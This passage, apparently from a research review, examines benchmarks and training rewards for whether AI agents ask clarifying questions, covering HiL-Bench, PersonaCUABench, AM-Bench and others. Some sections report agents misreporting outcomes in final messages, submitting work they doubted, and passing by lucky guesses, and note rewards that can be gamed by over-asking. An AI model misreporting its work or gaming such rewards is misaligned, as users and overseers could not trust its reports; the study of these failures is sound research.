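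| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |

GPT-5.3-Codex asked good questions but far too few. The SQL tasks have four blockers on average, and it asked one question per task. Since 55% of its questions addressed a blocker, it resolved about 14% of the blockers. Gemini resolved nearly as many SQL blockers as Opus, but asked almost 50% more questions.

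Opus resolved 61% of the SQL blockers but passed only 39% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each. An agent must resolve every blocker in a task to pass it. If Opus had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. With three attempts, it would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score. So the drop in its pass rate from 90.7% to 39.3% doesn't mean that Opus missed most of what it should have asked about.

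In the software tasks, a better Ask-F1 didn't always go with better work. Opus had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and the highest pass@3. None of the four resolved more than half of the software blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so many common programming practices that they fall back on them instead of asking. Models may more easily recognise that they need to ask about an unfamiliar business term in a database, but only Opus and Gemini resolved a larger share of the blockers in the SQL tasks than in the software tasks.

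### How the model families failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. On the SQL tasks, the GPT models' reasoning failures came mostly from acting on wrong beliefs. When the models had no user to ask, this caused 76% of GPT-5.4's reasoning failures and 89% of GPT-5.3-Codex's, and the shares changed little when they had one. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using a column called "economic_resilience" even though it had documentation stating that the column didn't exist in the database.

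Claude Opus 4.6 more often explored at length without taking the decisive step, such as running the query, which accounted for 82.5% of its tool-use failures when it had no user. It was also the only model the researchers saw state that a task was impossible. In 20 attempts it pursued the wrong objective or submitted something it had reason to doubt, and in 9 of these (45%) it had recognised the problem and submitted anyway. The percentage is uncertain because the sample is small.

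Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most when it could ask. Its failures from using a tool wrongly fell from 19 to 14, and the cases where it never took the decisive step fell from 28 to 3. Wrong tool use rose from 38% to 82% of its tool failures only because the other failures had almost disappeared. The researchers conclude that having a user prompted Gemini to act, but mostly incorrectly, whereas the drop in both kinds of failure suggests it did better than that.

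The researchers describe these patterns as stable properties of each family. The evidence is stronger for the database tasks than for the software tasks, where the models failed in more similar ways.

### Why GPT models seem to ask both too much and too little

GPT-5.2 appears to ask too much on LHAW, while GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 appear to ask too little on HiL-Bench. Yet GPT-5.2 asked about 1.6 questions per run on LHAW's MCP-Atlas variants, and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7 or 1.8 per task on HiL-Bench. The tests differ more than the question counts do. The MCP-Atlas variants had an average of 1.6 missing details, so GPT-5.2 asked about one question per missing detail. HiL-Bench has nearly four blockers per task, so a similar number of questions leaves most of them unresolved.

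The gaps are also easier to notice in LHAW, where an agent can often tell from the first message that a file name or format is missing. In HiL-Bench, the agent has to notice partway through its work that it has reached a choice it can't settle, and by then it may already have found a plausible column or function.

LHAW and HiL-Bench both instruct the agent to ask questions when needed, but LHAW encourages asking more strongly. Its instructions warn that information may be missing and say that an automatic grader will look for exact answers. According to the description Trinh and colleagues give with the HiL-Bench leaderboard, agents in that benchmark are told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't resolve something from their surroundings. Under those instructions, an agent has no reason to ask if it believes it has resolved everything.

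Results can also change a lot from one release to the next, so asking too much or too little should not be described as a lasting trait of GPT models. On the same HiL-Bench tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 25% of the blockers and GPT-5.5 resolved 53%, both with a precision of 53%. Pass@3 rose from 9% to 29%.

### Asking inside a finished product

The main HiL-Bench results come from running every model the same way in SWE-agent, a research harness. A harness is the program that supplies a model's tools and instructions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with harnesses that people use at work, including Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. With their default settings and their own tools for asking, Claude Code had a pass@3 of 3% and Codex 7%. Some of these products discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to doing the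 work, which is when HiL-Bench's blockers appear.

The researchers then added detailed guidance on asking, along with the benchmark's own tool. When told it would fail the task unless it asked, Codex asked an average of 4.7 questions, up from 0.5, and its pass@3 rose to 53%. The same approach raised Claude Code's pass@3 to only 12%, and the best combination of changes raised it to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code.

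GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise many gaps that it didn't ask about by default, though the new tool may account for part of the improvement. The rule that helped Claude Code suits HiL-Bench because the files there never contain the answer. In ordinary work the files often do contain it, and an agent following the same rule would have to ask the manager about the fiscal calendar even when it could find the answer in the eight old reports.

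### Tests with shorter tasks

Other tests isolate one part of asking. Pu and colleagues describe QuestBench as a set of reasoning problems that are each missing exactly one necessary value, so there is one right question. A simple example would define total sales as domestic plus foreign sales, give only the domestic figure, and test whether the model asks for the foreign one. In UserBench, a simulated user starts with a vague goal and gradually reveals preferences, which tests whether an agent can keep drawing out what the user wants. Neither test involves a long task, and there appear to be no published results for current models on either.

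*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) contains 2,250 incomplete versions of 750 programming problems, made by removing the goal or a technical requirement, or by replacing an exact term with a vague one. A scripted user answers the model's questions. The test measures the share of missing requirements that the model recovers and the average turn in the conversation at which it recovers them. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the requirements, after 1.5 turns on average, and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93%. Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4 turns on average. The average turn excludes requirements the model never recovers, so an agent that asks one easy question and stops can look very efficient.

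The scores are weaker evidence of whether a model would choose to ask. ClarEval's single-turn test, for instance, gives the model a short, incomplete problem and scores only the questions in its reply. Models that recover nearly every missing requirement in a short conversation may still ask nothing when they have files to read and work to do.

### Results for newer models

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. On the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues introduced, Muse Wonder 1.0 now scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3, GPT-6 Astra 65.3, Claude Opus 5.5 59.0 and GPT-5.3-Codex 4.3. The leaderboard doesn't name its measure, but the scores are consistent with pass@3 over the 300 tasks. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard and 24 in the original paper, so the leaderboard's scores are best compared with each other.

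The blockers are almost impossible to guess, so a model that passes three quarters of the tasks must be finding nearly all of them in many of its attempts. The original conclusion that leading models could recover only a fraction of their performance by asking is out of date. A pass rate doesn't measure how many needless questions the newer models ask. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers may have trained models on them or on similar tasks.

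Newer models ask much less in some other settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for varied simulated users, who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%.

The models in that test asked 609 questions, of which only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably welcome, because certain users had asked to review an action before the agent took it. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement, they often failed to meet it. On information tasks, they eventually met it in 10 of 33 such cases (30%), compared with 61% for the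 same requirements when they worked from the original request.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the model and the harness separately. Each of its 48 tasks had six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. How often agents asked, and how much their questions could have helped, varied more between harnesses than between models.

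Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench. The researchers instead estimated what answers would have been worth by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task:

estimated gain = share of runs with a question × (success on the complete task − success in those runs)

If an agent asks a question in 30% of its runs, succeeds in 10% of those runs without getting an answer, and succeeds in 80% of runs on the complete task, the estimated gain in success rate is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 21 percentage points. This estimate doesn't depend on how a simulated user behaves, but it assumes that any question, however vague, would have brought back all the missing information.

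Agents failed in different ways depending on what information was removed. With an unclear or missing goal, they completed 57 percentage points fewer tasks than with full instructions. With unclear or missing constraints, they completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that met the constraints fell by 73 points. Part of that fall is inevitable, since the test checks whether agents followed rules that nobody told them. But the researchers estimated that answering the agents' questions would mostly have helped them finish tasks and would have prevented few violations. An agent without a goal soon gets stuck and may ask, while one that doesn't know about a rule can finish the job without meeting anything that would prompt a question.

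Results differ on whether agents do worse when a detail is missing or when it is vague. In AM-Bench, missing information reduced success more than ambiguous information did. On TheAgentCompany, Pu and colleagues found the opposite for Gemini 3 Flash, whose pass@3 was 29.6% when they deleted details and 19.2% when they replaced them with phrases such as "the file". They suggest that vague wording leads agents to assume they know what the user means, while a deletion leaves a gap that an agent might notice and ask about. AM-Bench offers some support for this, because estimated success was higher with missing goals than with ambiguous ones once Huang and colleagues credited agents for their questions.

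## Where tests of asking can mislead

Most tests of asking score an agent at least partly on its finished work. An agent that luckily guesses what the user wanted can therefore get the same score as one that asks a good question.

### Successes that were guesses

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) simulates an assistant that sees through a user's smart glasses and operates websites for them. In 28 tasks, the user's request could refer to more than one thing in view. In one, the user asks for the candy right next to a blue bag of Airheads, but there are Trolli sweets to the left and Russell Stover chocolates to the right. GPT-6.1 Terra asked which one the user meant, was told it was the one on the left, and put Trolli in the cart. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added Trolli without asking. All four passed, because the automatic check covers only the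 final contents of the cart.

The four models passed 78 of their 112 runs on these tasks, and the researchers reviewed every pass. For each one, they checked the request, the video frames, the web pages and any messages the agent had received before it selected the item it kept. They marked 69 choices as unresolved, meaning that at least two readings were still possible and called for different items. Of the other 9, a reply had settled the choice in 3, other evidence had settled it in 3, and 3 were unclear.

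The agents asked a question in only 3 of the 112 runs, so a 70% pass rate on tasks about clarification is almost no evidence of whether they ask for it.

The agents' guesses were probably not random. Even if all 34 failures were also guesses, the agents guessed right 67% of the time, which is better than chance with two equally likely options. They may have used cues that the reviewers considered inconclusive, or the more obvious object may often have been the right one. The agents still asked too little, since a question took up only one of their 20 steps and the same models passed 111 of 112 runs when the request stated exactly what the user wanted. Some of that improvement, however, came from not having to interpret the video.

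Researchers can expose lucky guesses by changing the hidden answer. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) does this with models that can look up evidence before they answer. Each prompt has two versions that look identical to the model, and the same unchecked answer is right in one and wrong in the other. In 21 of 64 cases that required evidence, the model answered without checking, and 11 of those answers were right by accident. The model got 54 of the 64 cases right but had evidence for only 43 of its answers. When a program made it look up the evidence in those 21 cases, it got all 64 right.

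Guessing inflates scores most when there are few options. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates tests from 0 to 3 on how easily an agent could pass by guessing, and suggests a rating of at least 2 if guesses succeed 10% of the time or more. A test that depends on choosing between two calendars would get at least a 2, while one that depends on an unrecorded exchange rate would get a 0 or 1. HiL-Bench avoids the problem by rejecting any missing detail that an agent could guess, but ordinary requests leave out many such details.

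### More questions without better results

The number of questions an agent asks can also mislead. *PersonaCUABench* reran GPT-6 Astra with a requirement to ask at least one question before acting. Its 74 tasks involve either finding information on live websites or taking actions, such as booking a stay, on copies of real sites. Each task had a complete original instruction and four versions that simulated users rewrote in their own words, often leaving something out. The table shows the average share of requirements the agent met.

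| Tasks and request | Free to choose | Forced to ask | Steps, free to choose | Steps, forced to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, original | 0.762 | 0.776 | 41.1 | 49.1 |
| Information, rewritten | 0.582 | 0.549 | 37.0 | 50.0 |
| Action, original | 0.583 | 0.472 | 17.0 | 25.7 |
| Action, rewritten | 0.278 | 0.285 | 18.8 | 24.5 |

The agent took more steps in every row, but none of the changes in completion is clearly different from zero. The largest change, a drop on original action requests, has a 95% confidence interval from −0.250 to 0. It comes from 36 runs, in which five passes became failures and one failure became a pass.

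Those original requests were already complete, so asking could add little. All five new failures came from replies in which the simulated user mentioned a condition that wasn't in the task, such as a year that didn't match the website's data. The agent followed the condition and never submitted anything. A flaw in the simulated user therefore makes asking look harmful. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' replies added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it.

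On the rewritten requests, forcing the agent to ask questions didn't bring out more of the missing information. For information tasks, users had mentioned 75.7% of the requirements by the end of the conversation when the agent could choose whether to ask, and 74.0% when it had to ask. An agent that has to ask won't necessarily ask about the right thing, so the experiment can't show how much good questions would have helped.

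Comparing runs that contain a question with runs that don't is also an unreliable way to judge whether asking does harm. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review the work first and in 16% of runs where the user just wanted it done. Runs where the user wanted a review often fail the automatic check whether or not the agent asks, so questions would correlate with failure even if they did no harm.

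### When stopping counts as failure

In one of the action tasks, a user wants to hire a freelancer and asks to see a fixed price before the agent sends an offer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drafted an offer for $1,800, left it unsent and told the user so. The check gave it 0 because the original instruction was to send the offer, so an agent that ignored the user's condition could have passed.

Across nine models, 343 action runs scored lower with a rewritten request than with the original. In 138 of those runs (40%), the agent had correctly stopped where the user asked it to.

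User ratings can also mislead. The same simulated user rated DeepSeek 2 out of 5 for leaving an offer unsent and MiniMax M3 5 out of 5 for stopping at the same point. Across the 138 correct stops, the simulated users considered the job done in 62% of cases after reading the agent's reply, but in only 7% after seeing that nothing had changed on the website. They still had the original instruction, so they were partly judging the agent against a request they hadn't made.

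### Simulated users and real people

In most tests, the simulated user is given the whole task. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), its instructions include the sentence "You know what you meant". The scripted user that Li and colleagues built for ClarEval is a lookup table, which returns "Sort it descending" if the agent asks about the order of a list. In EgoUseBench, the reply arrives before the agent's next action. A real manager may be in a meeting when the agent asks, and may not know the answer.

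Perfect results with a simulated user can reveal little about performance with real people. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, wrote 50 engineering briefs and had language models turn them into precise specifications for design software. Having a program answer the models' questions from stored facts corrected all of the main model's remaining errors. Yang and Wang warn that this result doesn't show how the system would perform with engineers.

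*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. Both groups played the customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves airline and retail customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most simulated users based on general-purpose models than with people.

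The simulated customers gave more information at the start than people did, and complained less. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote as a simulated customer. A person might open with "I need help with a return", while a simulated customer would add a full name, an email address and an order number. An agent that receives all of this has less to ask about, so the test may not show that it asks too little.

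People also disagreed with the automatic check. They judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed.

The comparison probably understates the difference from real use, because the participants were playing roles. Their written instructions stated what the customer wanted, so they knew the answers too.

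*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o's success on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded on 39.0% of moderately difficult tasks, where the simulation predicted 60%, and on 30.8% of the hardest tasks, where it predicted 0%. Part of this difference was to be expected, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails a task five times may well succeed on the sixth. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the second group.

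Some simulated users don't stick to the intention they are given. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) checked simulated users' replies for eight ambiguous requests and found that those from a model with 7 billion parameters matched the user's hidden intention in all eight cases, while those from a model with 3 billion did so in only one. Other simulated users reveal too much. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* told its simulated user to reveal one detail at a time, but 31% of its replies to one assistant contained two or more hidden details. Some questions therefore recovered more than the design intended, though the assistant wasn't simply exploiting the simulated user, since nearly all of these replies were on the topic of the question.

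### Users who don't know or change their minds

Some tests include more difficult users. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) simulates people who answer vaguely, go off topic, contradict themselves, give false information or refuse to answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) varies how cooperative and patient its users are, but each user's hidden intention stays the same throughout.

A user may also have no answer to give. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tests whether agents can find out what a business customer needs from a database system. In one conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol ended by listing eleven open decisions, including which version of the database to use and what privacy rules applied. A project team would want that list before building anything. But the score counts only facts the customer already knows, so the agent got no credit for the list.

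A test in which the user's wishes never change can't detect an agent's failure to undo work the user no longer wants. Chen and colleagues had users revise their requests in 98 tasks, either while the agent was working or after it had finished. DeepSeek succeeded in 73.5% of tasks when the change came during the work and 53.1% when it came afterwards. For Terra the figures were 89.8% and 81.6%. Agents had fewer steps left after a late change, but they often failed because they hadn't undone earlier work. In one case, DeepSeek saved a lesson on ironing T-shirts to a playlist, and the user then changed the request to a tutorial on operating the iron. DeepSeek added a suitable tutorial but left the first lesson in the playlist.

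### Assumptions stated in the finished work

A test that checks only the result also gives the same score to an agent that states its assumption and one that doesn't. Suppose again that the agent is 70% sure the manager means the fiscal quarter. The right report is worth 100, and a wrong one is worth 20, or 60 if a note at the top states the assumption. Asking a question reduces the value by 10.

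| What the agent does | Passes the check | Average value to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 70% | 76 |
| Guesses and adds a note | 70% | 88 |
| Asks | 100% | 90 |

The manager values the note almost as much as a question. A pass-or-fail test gives the note no credit, and neither does Ask-F1. If a question reduced the value by 15, the note would be the better choice, but the test would still score asking higher. A developer who relied on such a test could end up with an agent that asks more than its users want.

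PersonaCUABench includes a rating for how an agent handles gaps, which counts stated assumptions and warnings as well as questions. But its published comparisons use only an overall rating from the same judge.

The test also has to check that the note is true. In PersonaCUABench, the agent's final message misreported the outcome in 45% of the information runs that lost points and 26% of the action runs. Simulated users rated failed action runs, excluding those where the agent was right to stop, an average of 3.47 out of 5 when the message was misleading and 3.13 when it was accurate. Training an agent on those ratings could teach it to hide its mistakes.

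It also helps to count wrong work that an agent presents as finished, because a count of correct outcomes doesn't show whether such work has increased. In Yang and Wang's study, better geometry tools raised the number of correct outcomes from 37 to 44 out of 50, but also increased the number of wrong specifications that agents delivered as finished.

### A test built on the quarterly report

A test based on the quarterly report could avoid many of these problems by using three versions. In the first, the request names the months. In the second, it doesn't, but eight old reports in the folder all use the same calendar. In the third, the old reports are split evenly between two calendars, and only the manager knows which one is right this time. The first version shows whether the agent asks needless questions, and the second shows whether it looks in the folder before asking.

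Each version would come as a pair of runs. The manager wants November to January in one run and October to December in the other. In the first version the request changes to match, in the second the old reports change, and in the third the agent sees the same material in both runs. The agent passes a pair only if it gets both runs right. With 20 pairs of the third version, an agent that always chooses the fiscal quarter will pass 20 of the 40 runs but none of the pairs. One that chooses at random will pass about 5 pairs, and one that asks and uses the reply will pass all 20. Reviewers could also read the record of each run, as Chen and colleagues did, and mark whether the agent had the information it needed before it filled in the first table.

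Asking a question would take off 10 points in some runs and 30 in others, and the agent would know which. Looking through the folder would take off 2 points. The table uses the same report values as before and assumes that the agent makes no other mistakes. Its middle three columns are for runs where a question takes off 10 points.

| Agent's habit | Months given | Answer in folder | Only manager knows | Average, price 10 | Average, price 30 |
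|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 100 | 60 | 60 | 73 | 73 |
| Guesses and adds a note | 100 | 80 | 80 | 87 | 87 |
| Always asks at the start | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Looks, then adds a note if still unsure | 100 | 98 | 78 | 92 | 92 |
| Looks, then asks if still unsure | 100 | 98 | 88 | 95 | 89 |

The best agent looks first in both cases, then asks when the penalty for a question is 10 points and adds a note when it is 30. The best choice changes at 20 points. A pass-or-fail check would give full marks both to the agent that always asks and to the one that looks first, and would give the two guessing agents the same score. The averages depend on the chosen values and the mix of versions, so researchers should publish the results for each version and try several penalties.

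The agent would get the 60 points for a wrong report with a note only if the note appeared near the top and named both the months the agent used and the alternative, and the figures matched the note. A vague note such as "Totals may depend on the reporting period" would earn nothing extra. A list of thirty assumptions would also earn nothing extra, because the manager would probably miss the one that matters.

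A few more versions would cover the other problems. In one, the manager replies an hour later that the board hasn't decided, and a good agent delivers both quarters or says which one it chose. In another, the manager asks to see the report before it goes to the board, and the agent passes if it stops at that point. A third leaves out a rule, such as one to exclude returned goods, because Huang and colleagues found that agents ask few questions when a constraint is missing or unclear.

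Simulated managers would be good enough for most of the runs. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set that includes both easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order. These people should be managers who bring their own unfinished reports, because someone who has just read the right answer on an instruction sheet can't show what happens when a manager doesn't know it.

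## Rewarding good questions

A reward for finished work also rewards lucky guesses, so a developer who wants an agent to ask can score its questions during training. This gives the agent direct feedback on each question and can take much less compute than scoring finished work. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model to ask about software issues but didn't reward it for solved issues, because a coding agent would have had to attempt the whole repair, in up to 30 steps, for every set of questions the model tried.

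To reward good questions, the developer has to define them in a way that a program can score. The published methods define them quite differently, and most of the definitions let an agent increase its reward by asking too much or too little.

### Paying for each blocker

In HiL-Bench, a good question is one that hits a blocker. Trinh and colleagues found Ask-F1 hard to train on directly because it gives the agent a single score for a whole task, so they replaced it with a reward made of simpler parts:

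reward = 0.3 × questions that hit a new blocker − 0.1 × all other questions + share of blockers found

Passing the task earns nothing. The table shows what five agents would earn on a task with four blockers, along with their Ask-F1.

| What the agent does | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Asks one question, which hits | 0.55 | 40% |
| Asks two questions, which both hit | 1.10 | 67% |
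| Asks fourteen questions, of which four hit | 1.20 | 44% |
| Asks four questions, which all hit | 2.20 | 100% |

The agent that asks fourteen questions earns 1.2 for the questions that find blockers and 1 for finding every blocker, and loses 1 for its ten useless questions. Its total of 1.2 is higher than that of the agent that asks only two good questions, although the second agent has a higher Ask-F1. An agent that finds all four blockers could ask 21 useless questions and still earn more than one that asks nothing.

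The reward is this tolerant because finding a blocker earns 0.55 (0.3 for the hit and 0.25 for the extra coverage), while a miss loses only 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit is above about 15%, and an agent whose questions all have a 15% chance will ask five or six useless questions for each useful one. The penalty would have to be 0.55 to make the agent ask only when a hit is more likely than a miss. Trinh and colleagues chose the uneven amounts to encourage the model to try out questions. That makes sense early in training, when a model that rarely asks has few chances to learn that asking helps, but a developer could raise the penalty later.

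The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 database tasks and tested it on 30 others. They trained a separate copy on software tasks in the same way. The benchmark's own tool answered the model's questions, using Llama 3.3 70B to decide whether each one matched a blocker. Trinh and colleagues report in their announcement that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on the database tasks and 17 on the software tasks, and that pass rates also rose. Since the reward didn't depend on passing, the model must have used at least some of the answers. Precision and recall both improved, so the model didn't exploit the reward by asking about everything.

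Each copy also improved in the domain it hadn't trained on, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. But it may have improved partly because it simply learned to ask more often. Both domains used the same tool for asking, and every task had several blockers, so asking more would have uncovered more of them in either domain. The test also included no tasks with complete information, on which a model that had only learned to ask more would have asked needlessly.

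### How much an answer reveals

A hit in HiL-Bench always earns 0.3, even if the agent had already worked out the answer and only wanted confirmation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* instead rewards a question by how much the reply helps a model predict what the user wants. The researchers write out the user's true goal as a passage of text and measure how likely the model finds that text before and after the exchange:

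reward = average log P(token of the goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(token of the goal | conversation)

Each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the goal. Averaging over tokens keeps long goals from producing larger rewards just because they are long.

Suppose the goal is only to identify the right quarter, and ignore the averaging. If the model gives the fiscal and calendar quarters equal probability and the manager's answer makes the right one certain, its log probability rises from log 0.5 to log 1, and the reward is 0.69. If the model already gave the right quarter a probability of 0.95, the reward is only 0.05. Asking nothing leaves the probabilities unchanged and earns 0.

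In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants to exchange size 6 sneakers for size 10 and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange earned a reward of −0.05, because the reply added words but no new facts. Asking about the payment method earned 0.65, which means the tokens of the written goal became nearly twice as likely on average. The second reply gave the gift card number, but it also repeated the size, colour and material of the old sneakers, which are all in the written goal. Some of the reward may therefore have come from the customer restating the request.

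The example also shows how information gain differs from value of information. The reward depends on how much of the goal's text becomes easier to predict, regardless of the consequences of getting that part wrong. Recovering a gift card number can earn a large reward because the number takes up many tokens. "Leather" takes up very few, but a customer who receives the wrong material has to return the shoes. The reward also doesn't subtract anything for the customer's time.

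The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a "clarifier" that works alongside an agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier decides whether to ask the customer something. Another language model played the customer, following the strict instructions that the researchers had adopted to stop generic questions from earning high rewards. All the training conversations were about retail orders.

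They then paired the clarifier with five agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose 3.7 percentage points, from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, and conversations were only 0.3 steps longer. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 points, or between two and three tasks out of 50. On the retail tasks it rose by 1.4 points.

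An untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters lowered average success slightly and asked more than twice as many questions. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, the untrained clarifier did about as well as the trained one (39.6% and 39.7%). The trained one asked 0.7 questions per task, compared with 2.7 for the untrained one, so here training saved the customer's time without improving the result.

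The weakest of the Qwen agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks when the customer was vague, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and 18.0% when the customer stated everything in the first message. Better questions could help this agent only slightly, because it failed most tasks even when it had all the information.

The researchers also changed the reward to see which parts of it mattered. When a language model graded the quality of each question instead, average success fell to 13.2%, below the result with no clarifier. When they rewarded only the probability of the goal after the answer, without subtracting the probability before it, success fell to 12.8%. The second drop is odd because the training method compares questions that the clarifier could ask at the same point in a conversation. The probability before the answer is the same for all of them, so subtracting it should make no difference.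 Perhaps the program scored silence differently in the two versions, or perhaps the drop was mostly noise.

### Too many questions, and questions too late

In another experiment, the researchers made the clarifier sample questions up to a set cap. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate cap, then levelled off or fell as the cap increased further. The decline was clearest on airline tasks. The researchers suggest that unneeded exchanges add material to the conversation that distracts the agent.

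Extra questions kept helping until the cap was quite high. Between caps of 6 and 16, success was still rising, while the total number of steps fell from 26.5 to 23.6 because good answers helped the agent avoid some mistakes. Beyond 16, conversations got longer without improving success. When the clarifier could decide for itself, it asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent succeeded on 17.8% of tasks. The two experiments generated questions in different ways, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the trained clarifier may well have asked too few questions.

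The clarifier can also ask too late. In one airline conversation, the customer wanted a cabin upgrade for "up to $600" without saying whether this limit applied to the upgrade or to the whole trip. The agent looked up the reservation and bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked what the limit covered. The clarifier can step in after any tool call, so it could have asked right after the lookup. The information-gain reward doesn't discourage late questions, since the customer's answer reveals just as much about the goal after the purchase as before it.

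### What matters and what the user knows

Vijayvargiya and colleagues wanted a model to ask about details that affect the result and that the user can provide. To find out which details matter, they began with 112 software issues that expert reviewers had marked as seriously incomplete, and sorted the missing information into six categories. They had GPT-5 remove information in one or more of these categories from other issues, and gave a coding agent 700 of the shortened versions. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the full issues.

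The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among several factors, to estimate how much each category contributed to success. Information about the error, such as the message the program printed, received the highest weight (0.34), followed by details of how to write the fix (0.18) and the software versions involved (0.16). Information about what the program should do instead received 0.11. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

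They also argue that people most often leave out the expected behaviour, which matters little, and less often leave out the error, which matters most. In the text, 65% of the incomplete issues lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack error information, but the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, people most often omit what the agent most needs, so a model that asked about the most common gap would also be asking about the most important one.

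The researchers used the full issue as a stand-in for what the user knows and can answer. A request for the stack trace counts as answerable if the full issue contains one. A question about the order in which a program's internal components run usually doesn't, since someone reporting a bug is unlikely to know.

The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

- the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the shortened issue
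- the share that aren't generic or near-copies of other questions
- the share that the full issue answers
- the average weight of the categories they ask about

A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two measures gets no reward. Without this rule, a model could score well by asking for facts it already has, because the full issue always contains the answers. A language model, Qwen3 32B, assigns the scores after reading the questions and both versions of the issue, so nobody has to reply during training.

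The researchers used this reward to train CLARITI, a module based on Qwen3 8B that asks all its questions at once before a separate coding agent starts work. In the test on 250 incomplete issues, GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full version of each issue. The table gives the results.

| Who asks the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
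| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its lead of 1.2 points amounts to three issues. About 26% of its questions were about the error, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. But the researchers didn't test GPT-5 with a limit of three questions, so the comparison can't show how many of its five questions GPT-5 could have skipped without doing worse.

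Only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, a share no higher than GPT-5's. CLARITI was less of a burden on the user because it asked fewer questions and a larger share of them were about the error.

The reward encourages short lists of questions. Each of the four scores is a share or an average, so one excellent question can score as high as five, and the model gets no credit for covering every gap. Suppose the manager's request leaves out the quarter and the currency, and a similar reward gives the currency a lower weight. Asking about both would score lower than asking about the quarter alone, even though the report will be wrong without the currency. HiL-Bench's reward has the opposite bias, since every blocker the agent finds adds to its total.

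Reinforcement learning, however, doubled the number of questions CLARITI asked, from 1.5 per issue after supervised fine-tuning. It also raised the share of issues the coding agent solved by 12.6 percentage points, from 24.2%.

Success fell to 32.0% when the researchers removed the score for important categories, and to 24.4% when they removed the score for answerable questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm performance by cluttering the agent's instructions. Their figures only weakly support this. Without the answerability score, 34% of questions were answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions raised success to 29.6%. The agent also did slightly better with the questions produced without that score than with no questions at all.

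### Counting the user's effort

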